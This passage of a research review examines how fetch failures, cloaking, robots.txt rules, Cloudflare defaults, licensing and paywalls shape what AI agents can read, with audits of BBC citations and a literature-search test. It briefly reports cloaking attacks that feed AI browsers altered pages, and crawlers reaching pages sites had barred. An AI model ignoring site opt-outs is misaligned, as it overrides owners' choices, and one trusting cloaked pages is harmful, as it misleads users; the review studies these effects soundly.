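| Never render | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 seconds |
| Always render | 80.3% | 0% | 100% | 20.6 seconds |
| Render if the simple checks flag the page | 81.4% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 5.8 seconds |
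| Render if the text classifier flags the page | 81.6% | 6.4% | 22.9% | 6.6 seconds |

For an agent that reads ten pages one after another, the simple checks would cut fetching time from almost three and a half minutes to about one. They also obtained slightly more usable content than rendering everything, because some pages were readable only through the static fetch. The zero for "always render" covers only static text, and almost a fifth of the pages still yielded no usable content under that policy.

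Rendering produced the main content for 75% of the static shells, but some sites sent the automated browser a block page or covered the article with a consent notice, and sometimes the browser failed or returned no text. When a site had openly refused the static fetch, the rendered fetch received status 200 in 43.5% of cases, though that status doesn't prove that the content arrived. Zhang also compared 47 rendered pages with the same pages in an ordinary desktop browser and found content missing from three.

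Zhang recommends that fetch tools report the type of response along with the text. A model that received the label "challenge" would have reason to treat the source as unread, whether or not a browser could recover the content.

### Pages that differ by visitor

Some sites treat software differently from people. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared visits by 26 participants with automated visits to the same pages. Beyond the homepage, sites refused people at most 0.4% of the time and standard automated browsers 3.9–7.2% of the time. These figures count only refusals that returned an error code, so they leave out any refusal where the page reported success.

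A server can also send a bot a complete page that differs from the one people see. It can recognise the bot by its user agent, its network address or traces of automation software. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) and *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (from the security company SPLX, 2025) both describe test sites built to do this, and AI tools read the altered pages. A length check would not catch such a page, and rendering it in a browser would not help if the server recognised the browser as automated. Whoever alters the page chooses what the agent reads, so the bias would probably favour the site's owner.

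These demonstrations show that the practice is possible, but not how common it is, and Zychlinski calls for a large-scale search. An older study is mildly reassuring. *UA-Radar* (Intumwayase, Fouad and colleagues, 2023) compared 270,048 pages from 11,252 domains, using browsers that gave their usual names and browsers that gave the name "None". The pages were alike before any scripts ran, but 8.4% differed afterwards, partly because of advertising and bot-detection scripts. However, the study predates today's browsing agents and did not test the names of AI bots, so it could not have detected a site that singles out ChatGPT or Claude.

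## robots.txt rules at reputable news sites and misinformation sites

A site can also openly disallow bots by naming them in its robots.txt file. Reputable news sites do this far more often than misinformation sites, so an agent that obeys the file may lose more of its good sources than its bad ones. The size of this effect depends on which bots obey the file, which sites enforce the block by other means, and which pages a search would have returned without the block.

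### How a robots.txt rule works

The file has a fixed address, the site's domain name followed by /robots.txt, and a bot that follows the convention reads it before requesting other pages. A news site's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The first group bars OpenAI's training crawler and its fetcher from the whole site, because every page's path begins with a slash. The second group bars all other bots from one folder. A bot follows the group that names it and ignores the group with the asterisk. The file doesn't name OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's index crawler, so that bot is allowed to collect everything outside the folder. An article could therefore appear in ChatGPT's search results even though the file tells ChatGPT's fetcher not to open it.

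The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Under the standard, a bot may treat a missing file as permission to read everything. Compliance is voluntary, so a bot that ignores the file still receives the page unless the site blocks it in some other way.

The absence of a robots.txt rule against AI bots is weak evidence that a site's owner welcomes them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

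### The gap between reputable and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose reviewers rate news sources for political bias and factual accuracy. The reputable sites had high or very high ratings for factual reporting, and MBFC placed them near the political centre or called them pro-science. The misinformation sites had low or very low ratings, and MBFC labelled them questionable sources or promoters of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

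The researchers requested each site's robots.txt file from servers in seven locations, in case the rules varied by region, and found no discernible difference. They obtained valid files from 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites, and searched them for 63 user agents used by AI bots. They counted a bot as blocked only if the file barred it from the whole site.

Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Sites without the file bar no bots, and misinformation sites lacked one more often. Across all working sites, the shares are therefore about 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

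In archived robots.txt files from six dates, the share of reputable sites barring at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

These totals include bans on training crawlers, so the figures for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages, are more relevant to live browsing. The share of reputable sites that barred it rose from 1.35% in September 2023 to 25% by January 2024 and 45% by May 2025, when fewer than 5% of misinformation sites barred it.

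Part of the gap may reflect size, since large publishers have staff to maintain such rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone does not explain it. However, among the 10,000 most popular sites, four of the 13 misinformation sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI bot. That is 31%, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites in general, though 13 sites are too few to show how much popularity matters.

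The ratings depend on human judgement and cover mainly English-language sources. They also apply to whole outlets, so they don't show whether a particular article is true. The study compared only sites at the two extremes, leaving out those with middling ratings and openly partisan sites with good factual records.

Blocking does seem to vary with an outlet's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets in September 2025. Among outlets with high factual ratings, 55.4% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets disallowed it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These ratings also come from MBFC, so the study is not an independent check on the link between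 blocking and reliability.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the political leaning of each site's audience, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. Sites with audiences far from the centre, on either side, were less likely to block GPTBot. A bot that follows robots.txt could therefore disproportionately lose access to centrist sources as well as reliable ones.

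### Why publishers opt out

Publishers mostly give commercial reasons for blocking AI bots. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search strategy at The Telegraph, said "there's almost no value exchange" because publishers need visitors and language models send few. He was commenting on BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, which covered the top 50 news sites in the UK and the top 50 in the US. According to Search Engine Journal, 40% of them barred ChatGPT-User and 49% barred OAI-SearchBot.

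FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* covers 70 large publishers and uses more recent files, from 14 July 2026. Thirty-nine publishers fully barred GPTBot, but only 16 fully barred OAI-SearchBot. FT Strategies says many publishers want to keep their archives out of training data but still be found in AI search. It adds that a public refusal can strengthen a publisher's position in licensing talks. The sample favours publishers already discussing licensing publicly, which may be why bans on OAI-SearchBot were less common than in BuzzStream's count.

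Licensing deals give different agents access to different sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but barred others. An agent can still have content from a site whose robots.txt file bars its crawler. The owner of El País has a partnership with Perplexity, yet the newspaper's robots.txt file bars PerplexityBot. FT Strategies notes that publishers can supply licensed articles through a private feed.

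Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites whose robots.txt files explicitly invited GPTBot, including well-known right-wing misinformation sites. The researchers suggest that the misinformation sites may want their claims to reach language models.

Publishers with exclusive reporting have the most to sell, and so the most reason to block AI crawlers in robots.txt. This makes the missing evidence hard to replace. Giving extra weight to the reputable sites that remain open would work only if the blocked sites had reported much the same things.

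### What the gap could do to the pool of sources

Suppose an agent obeyed rules that barred it from 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites in the study.

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites with a valid file | 3,179 | 493 | 13% |
| Sites that bar the agent | 1,431 | 25 | 2% |
| Sites still open to it | 1,748 | 468 | 21% |

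The misinformation share of the pool would rise from about 13% to 21%. The survey formula gives the same increase of about eight points, by multiplying the 40% of sites the agent loses by the 19 points by which the misinformation share is higher among the open sites than the barred ones. If the pool also included the working sites with no valid robots.txt file, which are open under the standard, the share would rise from 17% to 26%.

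The starting figure of 13% depends on how many sites of each kind MBFC happened to rate, so it is not an estimate for the web. Whatever the starting mix, the rules leave 95% of misinformation sites and 55% of reputable ones in the pool, which multiplies the ratio of misinformation to reputable sites by about 1.7. If misinformation sites started at 1% of the pool, their share would rise to 1.7%.

A pool of sites also differs greatly from the pages an agent retrieves. The pool counts every site once, so the BBC, which blocks ChatGPT's bots, counts the same as an obscure blog. A search engine ranks pages by relevance and other signals, and the agent opens only a few of them. If the first ten results for a question about interest rates all come from reputable sites and four of them block the agent, the agent can still read six reputable pages without encountering misinformation. Other outlets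 may also carry the same news agency report as a newspaper that blocks the agent.

The danger is greater when few reputable sites have covered a subject. Suppose four pages repeat a new health rumour and two fact-checks refute it. An agent that can open all six finds the refutation in a third of its sources. If one fact-checker blocks the agent, the share falls to a fifth, and if both do, the agent finds only the rumour. So robots.txt rules could matter a good deal for the questions on which misinformation is most common, even if they make little difference to most answers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not run any agents, so their study doesn't show whether the rules change agents' answers.

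### Which bots obey the file

The illustration assumes that the agent obeys robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. In early 2025, they changed the rules on one of their university's busiest websites every two weeks and logged each bot's requests. When the file closed the site to most bots, ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested only the file itself.

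A partial ban worked less well on ChatGPT-User. When robots.txt allowed access to only one folder, ClaudeBot kept to that folder, but only 13% of ChatGPT-User's requests were for permitted pages, about the same as before the rule. It is unclear why ChatGPT-User obeyed a full ban but not a partial one. PerplexityBot complied with the partial ban in 90% of its requests, compared with 20% under the full ban.

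New robots.txt rules may also take time to have any effect. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week.

In a more direct test in November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on two websites whose robots.txt files barred them. Both assistants read the file and did not open the pages. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers that apps in ChatGPT's store use to read the web. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one consistently fetched and obeyed it. The behaviour of the large companies' own bots is therefore a poor guide to how agents that rely on smaller suppliers behave.

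For ChatGPT, these results are now out of date. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI removed wording that had implied ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. In Chen and colleagues' autumn 2026 tests, ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt.

In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached barred pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name, according to TollBit data reported by Search Engine Journal. TollBit sells publishers tools to charge bots for access, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, but its finding agrees with OpenAI's own documentation.

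The 45% figure therefore describes bans on a fetcher that no longer appears to follow them. Claude-User does check robots.txt, but fewer sites bar it. In TollBit's data, 26% of North American sites and 9% of European sites did. Many older rules name other Anthropic bots and so don't cover Claude-User. In May 2025, for example, about 42% of reputable sites barred "Claude-Web", a name that isn't on Anthropic's current list.

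If 26% of the reputable sites in the illustration barred a fetcher that obeys robots.txt and no misinformation sites did, the misinformation share would rise from 13% to 17%. This is only a rough guide, because TollBit's sites are not the ones MBFC rated, but it suggests the effect on Claude is smaller than the headline gap of 60% to 9% implies.

### Blocks that a bot cannot ignore

A site can refuse a bot whether or not the bot obeys robots.txt. To measure these refusals, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage several times from one location, changing only the user agent. They began and ended with a neutral user agent and excluded sites that responded to it differently the second time, since an unrelated fault might have caused the difference.

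| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars ClaudeBot (May 2025) | 42.2% | 3.0% |
| Server refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| robots.txt bars Anthropic-AI (May 2025) | 43.6% | 2.6% |
| Server refuses Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Reputable news sites and misinformation sites differ widely in their robots.txt rules, but they actually block ClaudeBot at similar rates. For Anthropic-AI, an older crawler name, the gap in actual blocking is much smaller than the gap in rules. Among sites that refused requests under both names, only one of the 56 misinformation sites had also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with 230 of the 486 reputable sites.

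Some site owners may not have chosen these blocks. Liu and colleagues found that Weebly, a website builder, refused requests from ClaudeBot on its customers' behalf. If many misinformation sites use services like this, that could explain why they often refuse ClaudeBot but rarely mention it in robots.txt.

The results may not fully apply to live browsing, because neither name belongs to the fetcher that Claude uses to answer questions, and the requests came from the researchers' own server. A site that recognises Anthropic's network addresses might treat the real bot differently. Still, the results show that robots.txt files alone can't establish which kind of site is more open to AI.

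Companies that carry traffic for many websites can enforce such blocks on a much larger scale. Cloudflare already offered an optional switch for blocking AI bots in October 2024, but it had little effect on what agents could read. Liu and colleagues found it turned on at only 5.7% of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine.

Cloudflare has since moved towards blocking by default. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced in July 2026 that from 15 September new domains would block training bots and "agent" bots on pages with advertisements, unless the owner chose otherwise. The agent category includes ChatGPT-User and browsers operated by Claude or Gemini. Existing free accounts would switch to the same settings unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. More than 20% of web domains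 use Cloudflare, so the change could affect many pages. It also makes OpenAI's view of robots.txt irrelevant on those pages, because Cloudflare can refuse the request itself.

Search crawlers remain allowed by default, so an agent may find an article in its search results and then fail to open it. Under the July plan, customers who blocked training would also have blocked crawlers that combine training with search, including those of Google and Microsoft, and their pages could have dropped out of search indexes. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an approach shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and stay in search.

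Cloudflare's default depends on whether a page has advertisements, not on whether the site is reliable. A misinformation site that is funded by advertising and has a free account would block agents unless its owner changed the setting, while a newspaper without advertisements would stay open to them. The default could therefore narrow the gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites, while reducing what agents can read from both. But owners who want AI systems to repeat their sites' claims can turn the block off. Repeating the homepage test under the new defaults, using the names of live fetchers, would show which effect is larger.

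## The BBC's absence from ChatGPT's news answers

The BBC is the most widely used news source in Britain, and its robots.txt file bars the crawlers of several AI companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, reported that ChatGPT had not cited the BBC once in its answers to 100 news queries. IPPR put the same queries to three other AI tools, two of which cited the BBC often. Comparing the tools gives some evidence on whether blocking caused the BBC's absence from ChatGPT's answers.

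### The audit

Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that IPPR ran the test in October and November 2025. The four tools were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries at random, on subjects from politics to celebrities and sport. The researchers turned off personalisation and analysed more than 2,500 links, counting only those within the text of an answer because links listed at the bottom may not have contributed to it. Google showed an overview for only 61 of the queries.

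IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet, and Tobitt gives the leading outlet's share of all links to news publishers.

| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of links to news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | The Guardian (in 58% of answers) | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | The Guardian (in 53% of answers) | 37% |
| Perplexity | 36% | The BBC | 31% |
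| AI Overviews | 52.5% | The BBC | 41% |

With 100 queries, a share near 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction. The zeros are more reliable, because if ChatGPT had been citing the BBC in 5% of its answers, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be less than 1%. IPPR warns that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight".

A few months later the BBC was still missing, even from answers to questions about its own stories. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, each based on a story that one of six BBC regional services had just published. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. The researchers could not trace Gemini's sources as closely because its citations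 are redirect links that hide the destination.

### Blocking as an explanation

A robots.txt block removes a publisher from an AI tool's answers only if everyone who supplies the tool honours it. The BBC's file bars Perplexity's crawlers too, yet Perplexity cited the BBC in more than a third of its answers. The BBC threatened to sue Perplexity in June 2025 for using its content without permission, and Cloudflare has accused the company of using undeclared crawlers to get round robots.txt. According to Tobitt, Perplexity replied that it respects the file but also works with third-party crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements so that these suppliers respect the file as well. On either account the block failed, so Perplexity's citations of the BBC don't show that access is unimportant.

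Grok probably cites the BBC more because its developer, xAI, crawls more freely, as Suzgun and colleagues suggest. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that xAI's fetcher never requested robots.txt.

Google's two tools provide the best evidence that the BBC's own restrictions matter. AI Overviews run on Gemini models, yet they cited the BBC in more than half of their answers, while the Gemini assistant never did. If Google's search had ranked the BBC poorly, or the models had tended to avoid it as a source, both tools should have cited it rarely. During the test, publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results, but opting out of AI Overviews made them less visible in search. Tobitt doesn't say whether the BBC had opted out of Gemini, but the results are what one would expect if it had.

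The BBC may have covered the 61 queries that produced an overview unusually well, but that can't account for the whole difference. Even if none of the other 39 would have led to a BBC citation, AI Overviews would still have cited the BBC for 32 of the 100 queries, compared with none for Gemini.

OpenAI's statement in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* confirms that the BBC's absence is deliberate. The company said it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content in its responses. It added that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of publicly available sources, and that OpenAI is the only major AI company to have formed partnerships with leading UK publishers.

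It is less clear how OpenAI keeps the BBC out. Since ChatGPT's fetcher no longer appears to check robots.txt, a robots.txt block would have to work through the index crawler. *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, an analysis by BuzzStream, which sells marketing software, casts doubt on whether such a block is enough. It used data on 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google tools. About 70% of the ChatGPT citations in the analysis went to sites that barred ChatGPT's index crawler or its fetcher.

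BuzzStream's figures need some caution. It also reports that 82% of the leading news sites that blocked OpenAI's index crawler still appeared in the data, but a site could appear there because Google had cited it. The analysis also covers only one point in time. Large news sites are more likely both to block bots and to attract citations, so a site could lose half its citations after a block and still rank among the most cited. Comparing the same sites before and after they changed their rules would be a better test. Still, if the 70% is roughly right, a line in robots.txt does not reliably remove a publisher from ChatGPT. The BBC's almost complete absence then suggests that OpenAI also excludes it in some other way.

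### Why the Guardian came first

IPPR attributes the uneven sourcing partly to licensing. Under one deal, OpenAI pays the Guardian to use short, credited summaries and extracts of its journalism in ChatGPT. Such deals act as an access filter that favours publishers large enough to negotiate. IPPR warns that smaller and local outlets could be locked out if licensed ones appear more prominently in answers.

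However, the audit does not show that the deal raised the Guardian's position. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 queries. Its share of links to publishers was higher on Gemini, at 37%, than on ChatGPT, at 27%. A contract with OpenAI can't explain why a Google product relies on the newspaper so heavily.

A simpler possibility is that the tools cite the Guardian in place of the BBC. Both are large, free general news sites, and the Guardian led only on the two tools that never cited the BBC. The deal could still matter, since without it the Guardian might have blocked OpenAI as the BBC did, but the audit can't detect this. Search ranking could also contribute, but its effect can't be separated from the model's choices using citations alone.

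Models do have their own preferences among sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to search the web for products, hotels and academic papers and choose among the results. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, to separate preference from quality, and rotated the order so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

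These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at cases where the model chose exactly one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Merely relabelling an item as coming from a preferred site made models more likely to select it.

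Song and colleagues did not test news, so it is unknown whether models favour the Guardian. The preferences they measured for the most common websites were typically 15 to 18 percentage points, which would be enough to move a newspaper up or down the list but not to take the BBC from half of all answers to none. The models also largely shared the same preferences, whereas the four tools in IPPR's audit differed greatly in how often they used the BBC. Preference could therefore plausibly explain part of the Guardian's lead, but it is a poor explanation for the BBC's absence.

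### Whether the answers changed

Replacing one outlet with another may not affect an answer. If a user asks who won a football match, the Guardian and the BBC will give the same score. The risk is greater for political questions, because outlets differ in what they emphasise and whom they quote. The Guardian leans left. The right-leaning Telegraph, GB News, Sun and Daily Mail appeared in 4%, 3%, 1% and 0% of ChatGPT's answers respectively, so at most 8% cited any of them. This would be a narrow range of views for a question about, say, immigration policy, though the citations alone don't show that ChatGPT's answers leaned left.

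Suzgun and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect on content, because they scored each answer against the BBC's own report and gave credit regardless of which source the model had used. Grok 4, which often cited the BBC, answered 95.0% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which never cited it, answered 90.4% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85.0%. So most of the facts were available elsewhere. The gap between Grok and Claude is slightly smaller than the gap between Claude and GPT-5, neither of which used the BBC to any real extent, so other differences between the products evidently matter at least as much as access to the BBC.

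Multiple-choice questions make substitutes look better than they are, because a model can guess the answer or work it out from the options. On the American and Canadian questions, the models got 51–61% right without web search. In a separate one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the models had to answer without options.

The wrong answers show how a substitute source can change a conclusion. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. They attributed 39% to the chatbot finding too little relevant material, and another 33% to it finding a different source on the same subject and repeating that source's details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbots answered 10–12%, the figure on English-language shipping sites. In other cases a chatbot found a number for crude oil imports when the BBC story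 gave total imports.

Errors from a different source amount to about 4% of all 12,600 answers. Some of these came from other faults in the search, so the figure does not estimate the effect of blocking. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% for the other languages, and the researchers mainly blame search systems that favour English sources. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. The test also treats the BBC's version as correct, although the shipping sites' figure may be accurate for a different year or definition. Still, the examples suggest that losing a publisher matters most for news such as a village-level incident or a remark by a local official, which may have no substitute, unlike a national headline that many outlets cover.

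A model retains what it learned from a publisher before being blocked. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of Canadian current affairs. An answer could therefore reflect a blocked publisher's older reporting without citing it.

### What happened when broadcasters lifted their blocks

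The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study of accuracy, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters generated the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Many normally block AI assistants but temporarily removed the blocks for the test. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

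The study therefore measures how assistants use public broadcasters' journalism when they can read it. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. They found sourcing problems in 31%, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Among answers that referred to the broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies. The journalists may have been strict because they were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, though they did not know which assistant had written each answer. Restoring ChatGPT's access to the BBC would not by itself make its answers accurate.

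The EBU's figures also show that ChatGPT will use public broadcasters when they don't block it. It used or mentioned the broadcaster's content in 69% of its answers, compared with 84% for Copilot and Gemini and 91% for Perplexity. The contrast with IPPR's figure of zero fits the access explanation, but the EBU's prompts named the broadcaster, which alone would have raised the figure. If the broadcasters had also asked the same questions with their blocks in place, comparing the answers would have shown what blocking changes.

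In one answer from the study, Perplexity did worse than omit a citation by treating a lack of coverage as a denial. Journalists at Georgia's public broadcaster had asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) reports that Perplexity found nothing on the subject from the broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not done so. An agent that cannot open a publisher's pages could make the same mistake about a story the publisher had covered at length.

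### New opt-out rules in Britain

Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC before publishers had a practical way to refuse. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*, the order covers AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and Google's broader generative AI services. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers who opt out will keep their search ranking and that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. Google must also credit publishers clearly in AI results and give them data on how readers engage with their content there.

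The order strengthens publishers' position in licensing talks, but it could make AI answers less complete. If the BBC opted out, Google would have to find other sources for about half of the overviews in IPPR's audit. Payment might persuade some publishers to opt back in, but the order doesn't require it. In January the CMA said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers' content.

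Controls for individual pages may matter more for bias than controls for whole sites. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the regulator page-level controls were feasible but would need the full nine-month implementation period. With page-level controls, a newspaper could withhold only its investigations. An AI Overview would still cite the newspaper, so an audit that counted outlets, as IPPR's did, would not detect that the investigations were missing.

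## A literature search with and without a university login

Nobody has a complete list of the news reports that could have answered IPPR's 100 queries, so the think tank could count the outlets that ChatGPT cited but not the relevant reporting that it missed. Such lists sometimes exist for scientific literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 journal articles that the researchers already knew. Two of the tools searched both with and without access to a university library. With the login, one found nearly twice as many articles and the other found five times as many.

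### A search with a known answer

All 102 articles contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. David Schultz, one of the study's authors, had earlier led a review of how scientists use the term. His team searched Google Scholar, the subscription database Web of Science, and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies, and collected peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the Spanish plume, 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

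If a tool returns 42 articles in an ordinary literature search, a reader can check that all 42 are real and relevant, but can't tell whether the field contains 45 such articles or 450. With the full set, the researchers could count the missing articles and see who had published them and when.

Counting every article equally can make a loss look worse than it is. A tool that missed only the 84 passing mentions would lose 82% of the set but little of substance. Finding every use of an exact phrase also differs from finding evidence on a question. The human reviewers may have missed some articles too.

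### The first search

In late July and early August 2026, the researchers gave the same prompt to five tools: the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The coding agents run on the user's computer and can use a browser in which the user has logged in to websites. In the prompt, the researchers named the four sources that Schultz's team had searched, asked for as many articles as possible, and required evidence that each contained the phrase.

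Codex found 42 of the 102 articles, ChatGPT 40, Gemini 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16 of the 102, so it may have found more. None of the five tools invented an article. Each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance.

These numbers are a poor guide to which tool is best, because the researchers did not control logins and browser settings in the same way for all five tools and ran each one only once. Repeated searches can give quite different results. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI, ten questions and repeated them four days later. Depending on the question, 34% to 95% of the references in the first report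 reappeared in the second. The difference between 42 and 40 therefore means little, but chance is less likely to explain the difference between 42 and 7.

### What the login changed

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each coding agent twice with the same prompt to isolate the effect of access. Before the first run, they cleared the browser's cookies so that no website would recognise a subscriber. Before the second, one of the researchers signed in to the University of Manchester's journal and database subscriptions. The counts by period in this table are calculated from the researchers' reported percentages.

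| | Articles in the set | Codex without login | Codex with login | Claude Code without login | Claude Code with login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Wiley journals | 62 | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Other publishers | 40 | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Before 2000 | 18 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 2000–2019 | 57 | 21 | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| 2020 onwards | 27 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 25 |

With a university login, coverage loss fell from 59% to 20% for Codex and from 85% to 23% for Claude Code. Wiley, which publishes the Royal Meteorological Society's journals, accounted for 32 of Codex's 40 additional articles and 41 of Claude Code's 64. Without the login, Claude Code found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups.

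With the login, Codex gained 36 articles from before 2020 and only four from later years. Paywalls would produce this pattern, because much more of the recent literature is free. Hook (2026) reports in *The machine use of human beings* that 11% of journal articles from 2000 are open access, compared with 52% of those from 2020 and 61% of those from 2025.

Claude Code also gained 16 of the 27 recent articles, which suggests that the login did more than unlock subscriptions. The researchers confirm that signing in also got both agents past websites that had been blocking them, but their test can't separate the two effects. The doubling and the fivefold increase therefore measure the login's combined effect, and the effect of paywalls alone is probably smaller.

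With the same subscriptions, Codex found 13 of the 18 articles from before 2000 and Claude Code found seven. Still, each agent's results with and without the login differed much more than the two agents' results with it. A meteorologist in Manchester with a university login and a journalist at home without one could ask the same agent the same question and get answers based on quite different literature.

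### Barriers that a subscription does not remove

Without a login, neither agent could use Web of Science. Even subscribers can search only titles, abstracts and keywords there, whereas Google Scholar also covers the full text of articles. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar. Even with a login, an agent that relied on Web of Science alone could therefore find at most about a tenth of the 102 articles.

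Searching only abstracts helps somewhat here because it leaves out many passing mentions, but it could bias the answers to other questions. Trials that find a drug side effect are presumably more likely to mention it in the abstract than trials that tested for it and found nothing. An agent that searched abstracts for the side effect would then get too high a proportion of positive trials, even if it could read every article in full.

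Google Scholar adds another barrier by limiting automated searches. It interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and interrupted Claude Code after 15 results. Losing access to Google Scholar is a serious problem when the alternative database covers much less of each article.

Some sites also blocked bots from articles that anyone can read for free. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after one year, so all 11 in the set were free by the time of the test. Its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of them, but not Codex, which found eight without a login. Zhang's tests of web pages showed the same problem at two open-access publishers, MDPI and BioMed Central.

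*Weather*, a Royal Meteorological Society magazine, accounts for 35 of the 102 articles. For issues from before about 2005, Wiley's website gives an article's details and reference list as text but the body only as a scanned image, so a search for the phrase can't find it there. Of the articles from before 2005, the five tools in the first search found two of the 11 in *Weather* and seven of the 11 in other journals. Their apparent weakness on old literature may therefore come largely from this one magazine.

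The scans probably made these articles hard to find rather than impossible to read. The researchers' own PDF copies of all 102 articles contained machine-readable text, so an agent that opened the right file could have read it. But it would first have needed some other reason to open the file, such as a reference in a later article.

### The "missing middle"

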